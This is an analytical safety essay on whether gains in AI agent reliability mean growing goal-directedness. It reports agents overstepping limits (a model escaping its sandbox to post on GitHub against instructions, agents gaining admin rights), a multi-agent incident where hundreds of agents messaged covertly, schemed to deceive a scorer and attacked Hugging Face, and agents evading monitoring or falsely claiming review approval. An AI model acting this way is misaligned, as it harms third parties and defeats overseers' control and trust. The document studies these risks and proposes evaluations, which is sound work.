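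It is less clear how often agents stop on their own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In *SWE-chat*, agents stopped themselves much less often than earlier research had suggested, and less often than users interrupted them.

### Overeager action from one model to the next

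An agent is overeager if it works around an obstacle that it should have reported. For example, an agent fixing the login bug might lack permission to edit a file and use a colleague's password instead of asking for access. Under the behavioural definition, this counts as overcoming an obstacle like any other. If reliability gains are gains in goal-directedness, overeager action should become more common from one model to the next, unless developers train against it.

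Developers describe such behaviour in system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 give broader judgements.

| Model | Change in ability | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Broad improvement | About as little misaligned behaviour overall as Opus 4.5, but more overeager action when using a computer |
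| Claude Sonnet 5 | Better agentic performance than Sonnet 4.6 | Very low risk, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Better at coding, computer use and long office tasks than Opus 4.8 | No new concerning properties |

Abilities improved every time, but overeager action clearly increased only in Opus 4.6. The result for Sonnet 5 concerns overall alignment risk, which may rise simply because a model can do more. Opus 5 counts somewhat against the prediction, since it improved at long tasks without any new cause for concern. None of these judgements is a rate, so they can't establish a trend.

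OpenAI's account of its long-running model provides a closer comparison. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they work in, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways around them. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

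The commercial argument predicts this, since OpenAI had built the model for long tasks and it overcame more obstacles, including one OpenAI had put there deliberately. But OpenAI gives examples rather than rates. It also says earlier models were both less persistent and unable to find a way out, so some of the difference is in capability rather than propensity.

OpenAI paused access to the model, retrained it and added a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This suggests that some overeager action comes from losing track of part of the goal. If an agent told to fix the login without touching customer records forgets the restriction, it may look more determined even though it is pursuing only part of its goal.

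Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. If the retrained model is still as good at long tasks, a developer can reduce overeager action without giving up reliability. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model kept this ability, or how much of the improvement came from training and how much from monitoring.

The clearest evidence that rewarding success can encourage overeager action comes from the training of the research model that later drove the Hugging Face break-in. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the site had no function for this. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights and used them to change the time. Training rewarded this, but would presumably have given no reward to an agent that reported the missing function. OpenAI found that this sort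 of out-of-bounds probing became more common across part of one training run.

In preliminary tests on the same kind of task, OpenAI also found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the scaffold and instructions from its products. The models' abilities had not changed, so their capability scores could not have predicted the drop.

Even exact rates could mislead, because a better agent reaches more obstacles. Suppose an older model meets a locked file in 20% of sessions and works around the lock in 10% of those. A newer model gets far enough to meet the file in 50% of sessions and works around the lock in 5% of those. Overeager action then rises from 2% to 2.5% of all sessions, although the newer model is half as likely to work around the lock when it meets the file. To measure a propensity, testers have to count overeager actions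 per obstacle met rather than per session.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used the highly persistent research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other.

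METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the message board between 8 and 13 July. At first the agents asked each other for help. They then organised projects to deceive the program that would score them, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By 12 July they had gained access to private data and much of the company's infrastructure. Most of the runs ended early that day, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

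Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers that would pass. However, they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained by the required method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

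METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal solutions. Part of the evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and labelled the reason or reasons each attacker wrote down.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
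| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents gave both of the top two reasons, so these counts don't show which mattered more. METR's conclusion depends more on a further classification of each agent's main motive. The main motive concerned the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%, but METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

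A better argument for METR's conclusion is that many of the agents were confident their task was impossible and already had a way to produce the answer, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. They thought they still needed a way to make the answer look legitimate.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. But when one agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

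As a group, the agents were very persistent. They tried several routes at once, returned to the problem after failures and passed on their work when their own runs were about to end. It is harder to tell what goal they were pursuing. Some agents ended or wrecked their own runs to gather information for the rest, which makes little sense if each was pursuing its own score. But many of these agents thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they may have believed they had no score left to lose.

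If a task is impossible, an agent that reports this and an agent that spends four days attacking another company both fail, unless the cheating works. Their pass^k and time horizon could be identical, so a benchmark would not have distinguished the attack from giving up.

### What incident reports leave open

METR's transcripts came mainly from a search for agents that had used the message board. There is no matching set from agents that had the same tasks but never found the board, or found it and left. Comparing the two groups might have shown whether more capable or more persistent agents were more likely to join.

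The share of attackers using each model doesn't settle this either. The research model was no more likely to join than GPT-5.6 Sol if it accounted for 95% of the agents OpenAI launched, but 19 times as likely if it accounted for half.

The 700 attackers also can't be counted as 700 independent observations, because they read the same messages, took assignments from each other and mostly ran on one model. When the attack took off, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it. Statistically, this is closer to one event than to hundreds, and a different first message might have led most of the agents to do something else. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents.

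In its one comparison within the evaluation, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the more reasoning they were allowed. This could mean that longer effort makes agents more willing to break rules, or that it gives them more time to do so. An agent with a constant 1% chance per hour of finding and using the board has about a 5% chance over five hours and a 39% chance over 50 hours, even if it becomes no more willing. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to report the hazard rate at each stage of a run.

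People also hear about incidents because something went badly wrong, so researchers need to examine ordinary sessions as well to estimate how often these problems occur. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. In some cases, agents added code to the main version of a project without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

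Not all of these cases involve persistence. An agent that claims success on unfinished work has given up on the task and hidden the fact, but an agent that bypasses a reviewer may still be trying to finish it. A single misalignment rate combines the two, so it could rise from one model to the next even if agents were becoming less persistent.

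## What reliability trends say about risk

If gains in reliability are gains in goal-directedness, published trends should show how fast goal-directedness is growing. The measured rate depends almost entirely on the metric. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

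Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and barely visible on GAIA's questions. In January, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, an earlier estimate that fits the period of those releases better. At that rate, horizons grow 48-fold in 24 months.

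On the strong reading, agents therefore became either 48 times as goal-directed in two years or hardly more goal-directed. Fault robustness scores can't show which is true, because most of the models already score near the maximum.

### Why the trends differ

Much of the difference arises because a time horizon can keep doubling, while a reliability score cannot go above 1. On METR's tasks, each doubling of an agent's horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by about 1.8, so a 48-fold increase in horizon multiplies them by about 28. The table shows the effect of that improvement on agents with different starting points, assuming each agent finds all its tasks equally hard.

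| Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 76% | From 0.64 to 0.27 | From almost 0% to 11% |
| From 20% to 88% | From 0.36 to 0.57 | From almost 0% to 35% |
| From 50% to 97% | From 0 to 0.87 | From 0.4% to 76% |

The agent in the top row has improved enormously but become less consistent, because it used to fail nearly every time, which counts as consistent. A consistency score can therefore stay flat while time horizons grow quickly, and perhaps while goal-directedness grows too.

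Averaging also hides changes. Outcome consistency and fault robustness each make up one ninth of Rabanser and colleagues' overall score. If outcome consistency rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by only 0.03.

METR expects agents to become more reliable in the everyday sense. Its 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If the success curve keeps its slope, an agent's success rate on one-hour tasks will rise from 50% to about 95% as its 50% horizon grows from one hour to 27 hours. Users may not notice the improvement if they assign longer tasks as agents improve. But Rabanser and colleagues gave every model the same tasks, so longer tasks can't explain their result.

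They think developers may have deliberately trained for calibration and rule-following, which improved more than consistency did. If commercial pressure raised every kind of reliability together, consistency should have risen too.

The choice of tasks probably matters as well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind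 to predict how fast models will improve at them.

Agents also do worse on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do AI research inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

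The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The gap remains without Naam's extrapolation. METR's 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth of its 50% horizons, and a fifth of 27 hours is still 20 to 36 times as long as the internal figures.

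Impossible tasks could explain part of this, an objection Naam also addresses. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, that alone would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter. Failing an impossible task does not show a lack of persistence, so the internal figures may understate goal-directedness, just as METR's may overstate it.

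The two studies also cover different models. Rabanser and colleagues included small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while METR's trend follows the most capable ones. The newest models in their study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before those in METR's November update. Rabanser and colleagues also used one scaffold per benchmark, whereas METR adapts its scaffold to each model.

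Even within METR's data, some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with task length, so extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. An agent whose horizon grew from five minutes to four hours would have made almost half of its doublings below 30 minutes.

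The growth rate is nevertheless better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the November figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

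Neither trend can be converted into a growth rate for goal-directedness. Comparing how often old and new models recover from the same faults on the same tasks would give a more direct estimate.

### What loss of control would require

People lose control of an AI system if it acts against their wishes and they can't stop or correct it. A thermostat is goal-directed, but nobody fears losing control of one. An argument that reliable agents will escape control needs further premises:

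- The agent has a harmful goal, or pursues a harmless one by harmful means.
- The goal has a wide enough scope, in time and in what the agent is willing to affect, to make the harm serious.
- The agent persists against correction, so that it treats an instruction to stop as one more obstacle.

Success rates provide almost no evidence about the goal, because the tester assigns it. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment out of their study and use "safety" to mean that an agent's operational failures do limited damage. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intended.

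Time horizons bear on scope mainly by showing which plans an agent is unlikely to carry out. An agent that can't complete a week's work is unlikely to carry out a plan that needs a week of connected steps, but the ability to do that work doesn't show that it cares about anything beyond its current task. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a long software horizon doesn't show that an agent would be equally good at raising money or persuading people.

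Fault robustness is weak evidence that an agent would persist against correction, because a server timeout isn't an instruction to stop. Rabanser and colleagues' safety evaluation on τ-bench is more relevant. It checked whether agents made unauthorized changes, verified customers' identities, charged the right amounts and resisted attempts to get around the rules. The newest models committed far fewer violations, which counts against the idea that agents inevitably override more restrictions as they become more capable. However, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which could simply be a miscalculation. The benchmark also made following the company's policy part of the goal, so obeying it didn't conflict with that goal.

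Everitt and colleagues' view that goal-directedness is a prerequisite for some harms fits this list of premises. A prerequisite can grow without causing harm while the other conditions are missing, but its growth leaves fewer obstacles to harm. They also point out that developers could train on a measure of goal-directedness. Developers could then raise or lower goal-directedness deliberately, instead of changing it by accident when they reward success.

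### Capability thresholds

METR and AI developers use long-task ability as an indicator of capability, which doesn't require assuming that it measures goal-directedness. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes plans to find better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and to learn how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability. One practical advantage of this approach is that evaluators don't need to know an agent's goals to show that it can't do something dangerous.

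This reasoning has a gap when agents work in groups, because a single agent's time horizon is not an upper limit on what hundreds can do together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could continue a plan after individual runs had ended.

The argument that an agent is safe because it can't cause serious harm also gets weaker as agents become more capable. METR said in January that its test suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. Once evaluators can no longer support that argument, they need evidence about what the agent tends to do.

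Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a company should reassess the risk or strengthen its safeguards. An important threshold concerns how much AI contributes to AI research. Naam writes that Anthropic expects to soon reach "a threshold where AI doubles its pace of progress". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America summarises the assessment's finding as a possible doubling. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

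A threshold for research speed does not depend on the agent's goals. An agent that doubled the pace of research would cross it even if it were obedient. This makes sense if a company uses the threshold to judge when mistakes about alignment would do more harm, but crossing it wouldn't show that an agent had become more goal-directed. Time horizons are only an indirect guide to when an agent will cross the threshold, because research also depends on judgment, where agents lag furthest behind.

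### When reliability lowers expected harm

Rabanser and colleagues instead ask how much damage unreliable agents do. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They recommend that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, and set higher requirements for agents that work without human review. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

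Reliability can prevent accidents, but it can also make an agent more effective at the wrong task. To compare these effects using invented numbers, suppose an improvement in reliability cuts accidents from 20% of tasks to 2%, and each accident does one unit of harm. Suppose also that one task in a thousand is wrongly aimed, meaning that finishing it does harm, for example because the agent has misunderstood the request or is pursuing a goal of its own. The same improvement raises the completion rate for these tasks from 5% to 60%, and each one the agent completes does H units of harm.

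Per task, the improvement prevents 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 units of accidental harm. It adds 0.001 × (0.60 − 0.05) × H = 0.00055H units of harm from wrongly aimed tasks. The improvement lowers expected harm only if

H < 0.18 / 0.00055 ≈ 330

If an accident wastes an hour of an engineer's work, a completed wrong task would have to waste less than about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Most misunderstood requests for a website change would waste far less, but an attack on another company could easily do more damage than that.

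The limit is sensitive to the assumptions. In each of these cases, the other numbers stay the same.

| Change to the example | The improvement lowers expected harm if H is below |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| One task in 100 is wrongly aimed | 33 |
| One task in 10,000 is wrongly aimed | 3,300 |
| People spot nine in ten wrong tasks in time, and both versions of the agent stop when told | 3,300 |
| People spot nine in ten, but only the older version stops when told | 300 |

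Willingness to stop changes the limit about elevenfold, even though both versions of the agent in the last row could score the same on ordinary benchmarks as the versions in the row above.

The next improvement may also offer a worse tradeoff than the last. Suppose a further advance cuts accidents from 2% to 0.2% and raises the completion of wrong tasks from 60% to 90%. It prevents only 0.018 units of accidental harm per task, so the limit on H falls to 60. Reliability work mostly prevents accidents when an agent is very unreliable, but an agent that already works well has fewer accidents left to prevent.

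People will probably also give a more reliable agent more to do. If they assign ten times as many tasks after the original improvement, the total number of accidents returns to its old level, because 10 × 2% is 20%. The number of completed wrong tasks rises 120-fold. This calculation leaves out the benefits of the extra work, but total harm may not fall even when the accident rate per task does.

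### A reliability profile for banks

Financial regulators face this problem in practice, because a bank needs evidence that an agent will stay within its authority as well as finish its work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent that a financial institution deploys. Mike Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, led the US agency that supervises national banks. The proposal is a working draft, not a regulation, and responds partly to April 2026 guidance in which US banking agencies excluded AI agents from their rules on managing model risk.

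Each profile states how independently an agent works, where it may work, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Independence ranges from tools that only make suggestions to systems that act without approval. Hsu and colleagues sort actions largely by how easily someone could undo them, from reading a record to releasing a payment or giving another agent access.

They use Rabanser and colleagues' metrics, including repeated runs and robustness to disturbances, but do not combine them into an overall score. They also test whether an agent recognises the limits of its assigned work, asks for help, and reaches a safe state after a failure. For example, a payment agent might complete a routine transfer but have to pause when the amount exceeds its authority. An agent that fails a required safety test doesn't receive a profile, however good its average performance.

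Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent stays within its intended limits. By that definition, an agent that borrows a colleague's password to finish a job is less reliable. A company that pays for this kind of reliability is partly paying for an agent that gives up when it should, so the simple form of the commercial argument does not apply.

Reliability can also weaken human control. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system become slower and more likely to approve its actions without thinking. They suggest occasionally inserting an incorrect but harmless proposal, blocking it before it takes effect, and checking whether the reviewer notices. In the harm example, suppose reviewers caught nine in ten wrong tasks from the older agent but only half from the improved one. Even if both agents always stopped when told,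 the limit on H would fall from 3,300 to about 610.

The draft requires institutions to set minimum results before testing but doesn't give numbers that would suit every agent. Rabanser and colleagues mention much stricter standards in other industries, such as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000 for the highest level of industrial safety systems. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Five perfect runs on each of τ-bench's 26 usable airline tasks would only show that the failure rate was below about 2.3%, even if one treated all 130 runs as independent.

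### What evaluators could report beside reliability

Evaluators could inject faults and report the share that an agent repairs, counting only those that reach it. They should separate obvious faults, such as timeouts, from misleading ones, such as a tool that returns plausible but outdated data. Giving old and new models the same faults would show whether recovery is improving, which neither of the current trends shows.

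An evaluator could run the same task twice and change or withdraw the goal halfway through one of the runs. They would then measure how often the agent switches when the goal changes and how often it carries on when nothing has changed. Asking the agent for its current goal would show whether it had noticed the change.

**Stopping and deferring.** Evaluators could tell agents to stop at different points, including just before they finish, and record any work they do on the task afterwards. They could also put restrictions in the agents' way and report the share of encounters in which agents work around them. Some of these tests need to last as long as real assignments, because an agent that stops on request after five minutes may not do so after two days. OpenAI recommends matching the length of evaluations to the length of runs in deployment.

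These results are most informative together. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop but rarely recovers from faults may be acting out of habit. One that recovers from almost every fault, understands the instruction and still continues is much more worrying.

The more harm an agent could do, the more trials evaluators should run. If an agent obeys all of 300 independent stop instructions, evaluators can be 95% confident that it disobeys less than 1% of the time in similar conditions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need it to obey about 3,000 in a row. A fixed set of stop instructions would become less informative once developers trained on it, because agents can learn to pass a familiar test. Hsu and colleagues propose hidden scenarios that change regularly for their shared benchmark, and evaluators could also hide and regularly change the timing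 and wording of requests to stop.
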